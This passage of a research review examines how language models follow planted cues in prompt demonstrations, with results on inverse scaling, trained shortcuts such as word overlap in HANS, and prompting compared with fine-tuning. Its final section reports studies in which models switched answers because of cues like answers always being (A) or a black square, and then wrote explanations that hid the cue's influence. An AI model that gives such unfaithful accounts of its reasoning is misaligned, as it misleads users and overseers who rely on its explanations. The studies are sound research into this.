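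The problem added in the second row contained ten demonstrations of its own and a final bet whose outcome did not match its expected value, along with the correct answer, so it ruled out the outcome rule. The 62B model improved by almost 18 points. The 8B model barely changed, so it either failed to detect the counterexample or gave it little weight against some twenty examples that fitted the outcome rule. In Anthropic's models, adding such problems raised accuracy at each size, but accuracy still did not increase with model size.

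The left side of PaLM's curve is harder to interpret as an effect of size. Google trained the 1B model on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the 1B and 8B models differed in both size and amount of training data.

OpenAI's models also got worse on Hindsight Neglect before improving. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. GPT-4 also did almost perfectly on Repetitive Algebra. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether to count GPT-4 as part of the same series, since they knew little about its training. Its results show that a model can avoid the failure, but not that size was the reason.

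By 2025, the two tasks had become easy for leading models. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, varying how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. Most of the models had near-perfect accuracy, and the amount of reasoning made little difference. The study did not compare model sizes, but its results rule out the simple prediction that the decline seen around 10²² operations would continue indefinitely.

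If planted cues follow the same curve as Hindsight Neglect, Tang and colleagues tested only the early part of it, since their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Whether they do is unknown. PaLM and GPT-4 learned to avoid a misleading match in reasoning about bets, but nobody in these studies tested them on reviews where a stray sentence appeared with only one label.

### Could the models have seen the tasks in training?

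McKenzie and colleagues put the contest data online, so later models may have been trained on it. Song and colleagues warn that such contamination can raise scores on shortcut tests in general. A model trained on the Hindsight Neglect questions and answers, or on an article explaining the trick, could do well on those questions and still follow a new misleading pattern.

PaLM is the least likely to have had this advantage, because Google had presented the three larger PaLM models before the contest began. The U-shaped result therefore doesn't depend on contaminated data. The high scores of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 are more doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI released these models well after the data and several papers about it were public.

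However, exposure alone wouldn't guarantee success. GPT-4 still scored below chance on Memo Trap, another winning task, in which the model has to give a famous quotation an unusual ending. Skill at arithmetic can also explain high scores on Hindsight Neglect, since it makes the expected value of a simple bet easy to calculate.

Researchers could test this directly with little effort by writing new bets in which a different irrelevant feature, such as the day of the week on which the person plays, matches the answer. Having memorised the original questions, or having only learned to ignore outcomes, would not help a model on these bets. Without such a test, the recent scores are good evidence that leading models can solve these two tasks, but weaker evidence that they resist misleading demonstrations in general.

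### Explanations for the trend

#### Noticing more patterns

A model can follow a planted cue only if it learns the connection between the cue and the label. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning new connections from demonstrations, including spurious ones.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tested this ability by giving Llama models of various sizes sixteen demonstrations from five classification tasks and reversing a growing share of the labels. Larger models did better when the labels were correct, but their accuracy fell more as the share of reversed labels rose, while the smaller models' accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues describe this as a lack of robustness to noise, but it also shows that the larger models relied more on the demonstrations. When every label is reversed, a model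 that follows the reversed rule has arguably learned the task it was shown.

The OPT averages partly fit this explanation. All four sizes responded about equally to a whole sentence, which is hard to miss, but the 13B model responded more than the others to a single word. A larger model may pick up subtle cues that smaller ones miss, but respond no more strongly to obvious ones. However, the extraction results suggest the opposite, since the 13B model was among the least affected by a single marked word.

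#### Learning to do the intended task

Wei and colleagues attribute U-shaped scaling to a distractor task, an easier task that competes with the intended one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is to read off the outcome of the bet. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor and score below chance. Large models can also calculate expected value, so their accuracy recovers.

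This account matches the PaLM results, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would not settle the question, because the two tasks might help as well as hinder each other. The account also doesn't explain why a model that can do the intended task would choose it when the distractor fits the demonstrations equally well. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that capable models infer the task from the instructions and so rely less on the particular examples.

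OPT-13B scored 96% on ordinary SST-2 film reviews, so it could do the intended task, yet a single-word cue lowered its score by 20.6 points. Being better at judging sentiment could hardly have helped much. To resist the cue, the model needed a stronger preference for sentiment over the cue. Si and colleagues found such a preference in GPT-3 when the cues were punctuation and other surface features. The distractor account therefore explains results better on tasks that small models can't do than on easy ones.

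#### Attending to more features

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a larger model might be more easily distracted. They studied a much simplified network that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and measured its size by how many independent features of the input it can use. They proved that the best small network keeps the features that vary most, while a larger one also uses less important ones.

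Suppose the correct answer depends only on features that the small network already uses. If training prompts are long, the larger network's extra error is approximately

[(*r*′ − *r*)/*M*] × (*S* + σ²).

Here *r* and *r*′ are the numbers of features that the small and large networks use, *M* is the number of demonstrations, *S* is the strength of the useful signal and σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels. Error increases with the number of features and decreases with the number of demonstrations. Twenty extra features add four times as much error with four demonstrations as with sixteen.

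The error arises when an irrelevant feature happens to match the labels in a short prompt. Planting a cue creates such a match, so the theory gives a reason to expect larger models to be more exposed. It would also explain why size matters less for obvious cues, since small networks already use the most prominent features. But Shi and colleagues analysed random noise, which tends to average out as demonstrations are added, whereas a cue that always matches the label does not.

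When the answer depends on a feature that the small network leaves out, the small network makes an error that the larger one can avoid, so larger networks aren't necessarily worse overall in this theory. Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a second simplified network, whose size they measured by its number of attention heads, the parts that determine how it combines different pieces of the input. There, the ratio of the small network's noise to the large network's depends on the logarithms of the numbers of features they cover. If the small network covers 8 features and the large one 64, the small one takes in 4/7 as much noise.

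They looked for the same behaviour in real models by adding an irrelevant sentence to film reviews. On 100 prompts, they measured how strongly the final layer of Llama 2 connected the label to each sentence. The 13B model attended mainly to the original review, while the 70B model attended to both sentences. The irrelevant sentence was not correlated with either label, and attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence changed the answer. The result is consistent with the theory but comes from only two models.

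Of the three explanations, the idea that larger models notice more patterns has the most direct experimental support, which comes from the reversed labels. It explains why a cue could affect a larger model more. It does not explain the recovery in Hindsight Neglect by itself, but growing ability at the intended task is a reasonable explanation for that. Together, the two explanations suggest that the effect of size should depend on how faint the cue is and how hard the task is. That would account for the mixed results better than a general rule that larger models are lazier.

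### Newer models

The size comparisons published in 2026 test behaviour related to planted cues, but not planted cues themselves. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations that consistently follow a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific theory of physics. The final question calls for the true answer, and the prompt includes hints that the rule is only someone's private theory or has no official standing. The test contains 3,500 such prompts in seven subjects.

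Their main measure, the Reality Rate, ignores answers that match neither rule:

Reality Rate = true answers / (true answers + answers from the false rule).

Leaving out unrelated errors makes it easier to compare models with different general abilities. In Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, the rate fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion, while accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The larger models were much better at learning from demonstrations but slightly worse at recognising when not to apply what they had learned.

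Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, so they were a major cause of the errors. But the decline with size was only 3.5 points, and the task differs from a planted-cue test. In the film prompt, both the intended rule and the cue fit every demonstration, whereas in Li and colleagues' prompts, every demonstration supports the false rule, and the model has to reject them all using what it already knows.

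Li and colleagues also tested leading models, most of them trained at a much larger scale than the Qwen3 base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Reality Rate, at 55.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the lowest, at 13.6%. The wide range suggests that factors other than general capability matter, perhaps including how developers train models to treat information in a prompt. These models also differ in architecture, data and training, so the range isn't evidence about the effect of size.

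*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, a 2024 paper, tested whether models keep repeating an established answer pattern after it stops being right. Infants make an equivalent mistake, which psychologists call the A-not-B error, when they keep reaching for a toy where it used to be. In contrast to the work above, the paper found that larger models, and those with more and better pretraining data, were better at breaking the pattern. The cue here is in the sequence of answers and not in the text, so the result is more comparable to Repetitive Algebra than to the film prompt.

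Inverse scaling still occurs in current models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger vision-language model, one that processes images as well as text, did worse than a smaller one on a group of questions without planted cues. When both models wrote out their reasoning, the larger model's typical disadvantage vanished, but a clear one remained in about a quarter of the cases. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found no obvious trend with model size in how consistently models followed correlations learned through fine-tuning. It compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on the same data, and the smallest followed the correlations most consistently.

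To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare several models from one family, trained on the same data. They would give each model the same prompts with faint and obvious cues, on tasks that even the smallest model could do. They could then count how many answers switched to the target label to see whether larger models follow cues more often, without mistaking higher starting accuracy for greater reliance on the cue.

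## How this differs from shortcuts learned by training

Most research on shortcuts concerns training, where a model learns a rule from many examples and keeps it in its weights. A model that follows a planted cue makes a similar mistake, but it picks up the rule from a few demonstrations and its weights stay the same. Findings about trained shortcuts therefore don't automatically apply to prompts.

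### How gradient training produces a shortcut

Fine-tuning repeats one step many times. The model assigns a probability to the correct label of a training example, and the training program computes a loss, which is high when that probability is low. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If *L* is the loss, *w* a weight and η a small step size, the update is

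*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*.

A model comes to depend early in training on a feature that is easy to detect and predicts the labels, because using it lowers the loss quickly. Consider a made-up classifier with two inputs, *m* for the opinion in a film review and *s* for the Mill Street sentence. Opinions are hard to read, so *m* is a weak signal of +1 or −1, while *s* is +3 when the sentence is present and −3 when it is absent. The classifier computes the score *am* + *bs*, where the weights *a* and *b* start at zero, and assigns "positive" the probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)).

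If every favourable training review contains the sentence and no hostile one does, each update raises *b* three times as much as *a*. The sentence then supplies nine tenths of the score. By the time *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the updates are about 75 times smaller than at the start. Little loss remains for the opinion to reduce, so *a* almost stops growing. A hostile review that mentions Mill Street gets a score of −0.5 + 4.5 = 4, and the classifier classifies it as positive with 98% probability.

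Counterexamples in the training data work against the shortcut. A hostile review containing the cue sentence would have a high loss and cause a large update away from the cue. With enough updates, even a few such reviews would push this classifier towards relying on the opinion, because it has no other feature that could explain them, whereas a language model has many.

In real models, a stronger spurious correlation doesn't always do more damage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers, setting the correlation at 10% or 90%. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

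### Word overlap in natural language inference

The best-known shortcut that language models learn in training occurs when they decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

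They studied three versions of the rule. In the broadest, all the hypothesis's words appear somewhere in the premise. In the second, the words appear in the premise as an unbroken string, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is followed by "The actor danced". In the third, the words form a complete grammatical unit within the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is followed by "The artist slept".

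The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs, and far more of them fit these rules than contradict them. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI, including Google's BERT, and then tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs they generated from templates. The rules give the wrong answer for half of the HANS pairs. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, and BERT's results there were as follows.

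| Rule | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that contradict | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken string | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

Crowd workers scored 76% overall on the pairs and did about equally well whether or not the answer was entailment, so the pairs were not simply too hard.

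The 261 contradicting pairs might have corrected the broadest rule, but 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning another shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

BERT probably encoded the grammatical information it needed to do better. An earlier study found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI did too little to train the model to use this information.

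Adding training examples largely fixed the problem. When the researchers added 30,000 new pairs of the same kinds as those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT scored 100% in all six groups. But the result depended on which examples they added. In one run, they included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and left out those that did. BERT's accuracy on the missing kind fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailment".

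### What changes when the examples are in a prompt

BERT learned its overlap rule from thousands of supporting pairs, whereas most of Tang and colleagues' prompts contained four demonstrations. A language model reads these demonstrations while computing its answer and keeps nothing from them for the next prompt. A developer has to change the weights to remove a trained shortcut, but a user can remove the Mill Street rule by deleting a sentence. However, a company that sends the same faulty prompt with every request will get the same errors every time.

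A model's weights still affect how it uses a prompt. Pretraining, itself a long run of gradient updates, gave the model its ability to pick up patterns from context and its preferences among those patterns (the prior in the Bayesian account). A model that follows Mill Street has a general tendency to pick up such patterns from training, but it gets the specific link between the street and the label from the prompt.

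Training also has a corrective step that in-context learning lacks. If a rule gives the wrong label for a training example, the loss rises and the next update pushes the model away from that rule. A model reading a prompt may use a contradicting demonstration as evidence against a rule, but no separate procedure checks the rule against the demonstrations and corrects it.

A model can encounter the same regularity in training or in a prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023) built demonstrations in which patterns from HANS matched the labels, and compared the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without them. Patterns based on passives and on certain verbs misled both models, while one based on relative clauses had little effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4.

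### Following a rule or comparing examples

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, asked whether a network treats the same kind of evidence differently when it comes from training and when it comes from context. They used a partial-exposure test, which shows a learner three of the four combinations of two features and asks about the fourth. The first feature is A or B, and the second is X or W. In terms of film reviews, the test would look like this:

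| Combination | Film version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AX | Favourable, with the Mill Street sentence | positive |
| AW | Favourable, without it | positive |
| BW | Hostile, without it | negative |
| BX | Hostile, with it | ? |

The first feature is enough to explain all three labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest sufficient rule will give BX the same label as BW. Chan and colleagues call this rule-based generalization. An exemplar-based learner instead compares BX with each example it has seen. BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so this learner will choose each of their labels about half the time.

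Chan and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch on artificial data, where each feature was a list of 32 numbers. To test learning from weights, they kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the context with unhelpful examples. These networks always gave BX the same label as BW, so they were entirely rule-based.

To test learning from context, the researchers trained other networks on sequences in which the labels changed at random, so the networks had to get each label from the examples in the context. Either way of generalizing would have worked in this training. The researchers then presented AX, AW and BW in the context and asked about BX. The networks gave the labels of AX and BW equally often, so their generalization was exemplar-based. The context also contained a third label, which the networks did not choose, so they were not simply guessing.

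This difference depends on the training data. When the training sequences rewarded giving BX the label of BW, the networks learned to generalize by rule from context too.

Chan and colleagues then gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a version in words. The prompt stated six times, in shuffled order, that a red triangle is "hib", a red square is "hib" and a blue square is "fep", then asked about a blue triangle. Colour predicted the label in this version, and shape did in another. Because the model might already favour one feature, they also ran a control without the red square, so that colour and shape fitted the labels equally well. The model leaned towards colour in the control.

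The study measured rule-based behaviour by how much more often a model used the predictive feature than it did in the control. The 70-billion-parameter model used it more often for both colour and shape. The 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and the 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many simple rules and that larger models learn more from this structure.

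Unlike the film version of the test, the film prompt includes AX and BW but never AW, because both favourable reviews contain the sentence. This matches the control, where neither feature explains the labels better and the answer depends on the model's prior preference. Even a perfectly rule-based model could therefore base its answer on Mill Street.

If only some of the favourable reviews contain the sentence, the two kinds of learner should behave differently, but both should follow the cue less. Suppose one of four positive demonstrations has the sentence and none of the four negative ones does. A rule-based learner can ignore the sentence, because opinion alone explains all eight labels. For an exemplar-based learner, a hostile review with the sentence shares the sentence with one positive demonstration and its opinion with four negative ones. Yet Tang and colleagues found a larger drop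 with one cued demonstration than with four. Neither account predicts that, so other influences, such as the order of the demonstrations or how much the cue stands out, may matter more in real prompts.

Chan and colleagues also did not test competition between a familiar task and an irrelevant cue. Colour and shape are equally reasonable features, and the labels were nonsense words, so nothing in the prompt indicated the intended task the way the labels "positive" and "negative" would. They tested learning from weights only in the small networks, because testing it in a large language model would have required controlling the model's training data. A rule-based learner can also learn the wrong rule, as BERT did with its overlap rule, which is simple and uses few features.

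### The same examples given to both methods

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, made the comparison in Meta's pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which can be plotted as a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes, which the researchers named "Baz" and "Rud". They gave the model up to 200 examples per class, either in its prompt or as training data, and tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

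Both methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but they made different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to judge new pairs by whether they repeated a number it had already seen. It also tended to judge them by which of the two numbers was larger, which is the correct rule only when the dividing line is at 45 degrees. Its answers implied a steeper line than the true one at 30 degrees and a flatter one at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model also did better at some angles than others, but its answers were less strongly biased towards 45 degrees.

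The order of the labels could override the numbers. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between class 1 and class 2, the model put every new pair in class 1, the next label in the sequence. It did this in all ten sets of examples, even for pairs that the prompt had labelled as class 2. More complicated patterns, such as one that repeated only after eight labels, had little or no effect. Confavreux and colleagues reported this test only for in-context learning, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would have avoided the problem.

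The film prompt at the start has the same weakness. Its labels run positive, negative, positive, negative, which balances the prompt but can also add a second cue. A model that continued the sequence would answer "positive", and so would a model that followed the Mill Street cue. Four labels may be too few to produce the effect, but an experimenter should shuffle the order to be sure.

The two methods also affected the model's internal activity differently. After fine-tuning, activity in the middle layers fell into two clusters, one for each label, and most other information about the numbers disappeared. When the model learned from examples in the prompt, its activity still reflected the individual inputs. Losing that information may make it harder for a fine-tuned model to adapt when a cue stops working, but Confavreux and colleagues present this link between internal activity and behaviour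 only as a correlation.

### Is prompting more robust than fine-tuning?

Several papers have compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on data where a shortcut fails. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave a GPT-3 model sixteen random demonstrations and compared it with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on the full training sets. Besides inference, they tested the models on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set for that task is QQP, and in the challenge set, PAWS, shared words no longer reliably indicate shared meaning.

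| Accuracy | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

Si, Gan and colleagues conclude that prompting GPT-3 is more robust, because its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on inference and 9.8 on questions. But the fall on inference was small mostly because GPT-3 started from a lower accuracy, and RoBERTa scored higher than GPT-3 on HANS itself. The difference of over 30 points on PAWS is much more convincing.

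But GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and the two models were given very different evidence. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 pairs, out of 392,702 in MNLI, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Fewer than one in ten random sets of sixteen demonstrations would contain any such pair. Weaker forms of overlap may be more common, but in most prompts GPT-3 had almost no opportunity to learn the rule that HANS tests. The result is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-3 would do if the shortcut worked in its demonstrations.

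Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on models of the same size. They used seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, gave both methods sixteen examples, and repeated the test with ten different sets of examples. They measured accuracy on the part of HANS that tests word overlap. Fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points more accurate in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but the methods were within 2 points of each other at 30 billion.

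Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless say that fine-tuning did better in the largest model. That conclusion seems to depend on how they chose among the versions of the model saved during training. Fine-tuning looked stronger when they chose by accuracy on HANS, but its advantage at 30 billion parameters disappeared when they chose by accuracy on ordinary data, as most developers would have to. They also found that checking just fifty challenge examples was enough to identify the good versions, so a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut could get some of the benefit.

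With more training data, the larger models improved on HANS, but the smallest improved only on ordinary pairs. So fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen a shortcut, even on data that mostly supports it. But sixteen random MNLI pairs include hardly any with complete overlap, so this comparison, like the one with GPT-3, measures how well each method learns the general task more than how well it resists a misleading pattern.

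Prompting has done better than fine-tuning in tests of other abilities. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or as training data. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. The model then had to pick the name that matched a description. It scored almost perfectly with the facts in its prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen in the answer position during training, whatever the question. This too is a shortcut learned by training, though the researchers didn't plant it. Prompting also did better on simple logical deductions, but it helped little when the model had only one fact about a category.

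Yin, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Deeper Insights Without Updates* that models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters also picked up hidden regularities better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. In one such regularity, the answer to a sequence depends on whether something is odd or even. This ability could be a disadvantage with planted cues, because a stray sentence that always appears with one label is also a hidden regularity.

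Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that unfair set-ups explain much of the disagreement between such studies. They note that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which may have been too little. Their experiment used artificial languages, each defined by a grammar that generates strings of symbols, so no model could have seen the data before. They gave 18 models the same strings through both fine-tuning and in-context learning, then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

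Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, but neither method was better on related languages. The two methods assigned similar probabilities while the models had only partly learned the language, and the probabilities differed more as the models improved. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used, while fine-tuning hardly did. On MNLI, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did generalize better to unfamiliar data, as Mosbach and colleagues had, so the choice of task alone can change the ranking.

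Only Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave comparable misleading cues to both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. They suggest that fine-tuning or pretraining gives related expressions similar internal representations, so that a link learned for "burger" could extend to "steak". The topic effects were weaker in prompts, but eight demonstrations contain far less evidence than a training set. The result therefore doesn't show which method is less affected by such cues.

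These studies don't support a general ranking. Researchers could settle part of the question by adding the Mill Street sentence to the favourable reviews in one set of examples, then giving that set to the same model once as a prompt and once, separately, as training data. Both versions would be tested on the same conflict test set. The comparison would have to be repeated with different numbers of examples, since four may be enough for a prompt but too few for fine-tuning to have much effect.

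### Training a model to ignore cues in its context

Developers can also use gradient training to change how a model learns from context. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this with photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird. They trained an 80-million-parameter network on sequences of up to 512 labelled pictures followed by a new one. In each class, 10% of the pictures had the wrong background.

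With ordinary training, the network was no more accurate on the hardest kind of picture after 512 examples than after two. The task was the same in every sequence, so the network had stored the solution in its weights and ignored the examples. The researchers therefore rearranged the list of numbers representing each picture, using a different order for every sequence, so that no fixed rule would work and the network had to use the examples. They also inserted extra test pictures throughout each sequence and computed the loss only on those. The background matched the bird in only half of these pictures, so relying on it no longer lowered the loss.

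The resulting network outperformed two standard training methods on the hardest pictures at almost every number of examples. It also learned unrelated tasks from context, as long as they had no misleading feature. But it had mostly learned to ignore backgrounds rather than to recognise misleading features in general. When it had to classify the backgrounds instead, with the birds as the misleading feature, its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% on the hardest pictures. With a much stronger background signal, it correctly classified all the pictures with matching backgrounds and no others.

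Training on more varied tasks helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues generated many tasks from pairs of animal and plant species, copying randomly chosen features from one species into some pictures of the other. A network trained on these tasks handled unseen species and did better than the standard methods on the original bird pictures. But it failed completely with the strongest background signal, where the standard methods retained some accuracy.

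A context of 512 pictures also included counterexamples, about 25 water birds on land and about 25 land birds on water, so the network had evidence that the background was unreliable. Most planted-cue prompts contain no such evidence, so the model would have to learn to prefer the intended task during training.

### Shortcuts from training that surface in prompts

Even a prompt without a planted cue can trigger a shortcut that the model learned during training. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied associations between grammatical patterns and subject areas. If questions about countries usually have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model may learn to answer that sequence of parts of speech with the name of a country. In their opening example, a model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answers "France".

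To create the association themselves, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 facts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in the pattern of another type. They also replaced words in the patterns with synonyms, antonyms or random words, or rephrased the whole sentence. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with the usual pattern, then with the other type's pattern.

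| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonyms | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Random words | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Rephrased | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

With another type's pattern, accuracy on the training wording fell by 41 to 54 points. The names were the same in both tests, so the models had not just memorised which names belong together. Antonyms hardly changed accuracy with the usual pattern, which suggests that the models made little use of the stated relation between the two names. But the random-word results don't fit the opening example well, because grammar alone rarely produced the right answer once the words made no sense.

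Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in models they had not fine-tuned. When classifying tweets by sentiment, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% if the instruction used synonyms within a familiar pattern and 48% if the pattern came from another task. In the same comparison on an inference task, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 84% and 81%, so the size of the effect varies widely.

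A trained association like this can look like a planted cue if the experimenter happens to use a phrase that the model already links with a label. Moving the phrase from the "positive" demonstrations to the "negative" ones would help to tell them apart. The phrase's effect on the answers should reverse if the model learned the link from the prompt. If the link came from training, the phrase should keep favouring the same label, at least until the demonstrations outweigh the trained association.

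## Testing reasoning models and reading their explanations

Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experimenters can therefore check both whether a model followed a planted cue and whether its explanation mentions the cue. A model may follow the cue but give a different reason for its answer.

Scoring a reasoning model also takes more work. In the film prompt, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A model that reasons first may write several thousand characters before answering, so the experimenter has to wait for the whole response and read it.

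### Demonstrations whose answer is always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice demonstrations so that the correct answer was always (A). Chua and colleagues, who include Turpin, write that models then produced reasoning to justify (A) on a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 often chose (A) but never mentioned the reordering, and they argued for their answers in detail even when the cue had led them to a wrong one.

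Turpin and colleagues asked a model whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. It is, because footballers often shoot from outside the eighteen-yard box. When the prompt contained a cue pointing to the wrong answer, the model wrote that "shot from outside the eighteen" was "not a common phrase in soccer". The cue changed both the model's answer and its argument, and a reader who saw only the argument could not have guessed that a cue was responsible.

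*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that reordering the options changed up to 36% of answers. When the favoured option was wrong, accuracy fell because models switched to it from the right answer. Since 36% is the maximum, the typical loss must have been smaller.

An answer's position seems to matter much less when no demonstrations link that position to the correct answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions, and in one condition moved a chosen wrong answer to (A) without showing any demonstrations. The models switched to that answer in only 186 of 5,976 cases, or about 3%. The comparison with Turpin and colleagues' results is loose because Young tested newer models, but it suggests that the demonstrations caused most of the earlier effect.

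With the always-(A) prompt, a model that only repeats the previous answer will look as if it had linked position with correctness. Liu's prompts with identical labels have the same drawback. A mark that moves from letter to letter avoids it.

### The black square

Chua and Evans print a full prompt that uses the black-square cue from Chua and colleagues. It has four easy demonstrations, including a multiplication problem and a puzzle about who is telling the truth, with the square beside the correct answers, (B), (B), (D) and (A). The final question describes a couple who put a candidate's sign in their front yard and asks which step of the advertising campaign this represents. The options are identification, legitimacy, penetration and participation, and the square is beside "legitimacy".

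Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which GPT-3.5, or a version they had fine-tuned, gave the answer that a cue pointed to. The responses covered all the cues in their study, and none mentioned the cue's influence when the cue was a square.

### How often models follow the square and admit it

Chua and Evans repeated the test on three reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through long chains of thought. They also tested seven ordinary models, which can reason step by step but lack that training. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects.

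They counted a response as a switch only if it met two conditions. If *M* is the model's final answer, then

*M*(prompt) = A and *M*(prompt + cue pointing to B) = B,

where A and B stand for any two different options. The square could be beside any option, but they calculated switching rates only on questions where it was not beside the model's original answer. The models answered most questions correctly without a cue, so a switch usually made the answer wrong.

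To measure how often models switch answers by chance, Chua and Evans added the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" to the prompt. Between 1.1% and 4.2% of answers changed, depending on the model.

GPT-4o then judged whether each switched response acknowledged the cue's influence. It had to quote the relevant passages and return "true" only if the response clearly stated that the cue had led to its answer. Responses that only described the square, or mentioned it and then rejected it, did not count. Chua and Evans checked some of the verdicts by hand. When they tried other instructions for the judge, the rates changed by similar amounts for all models, so the differences between models are more reliable than the individual percentages.

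In the table, the admission rates are shares of the switched answers. The last column shows how often the neutral phrase changed an answer.

| Model | Switched, black square | Admitted, black square | Switched, white square | Admitted, white square | Changed by neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% | 8.2% | 22.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
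| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% | 14.4% | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
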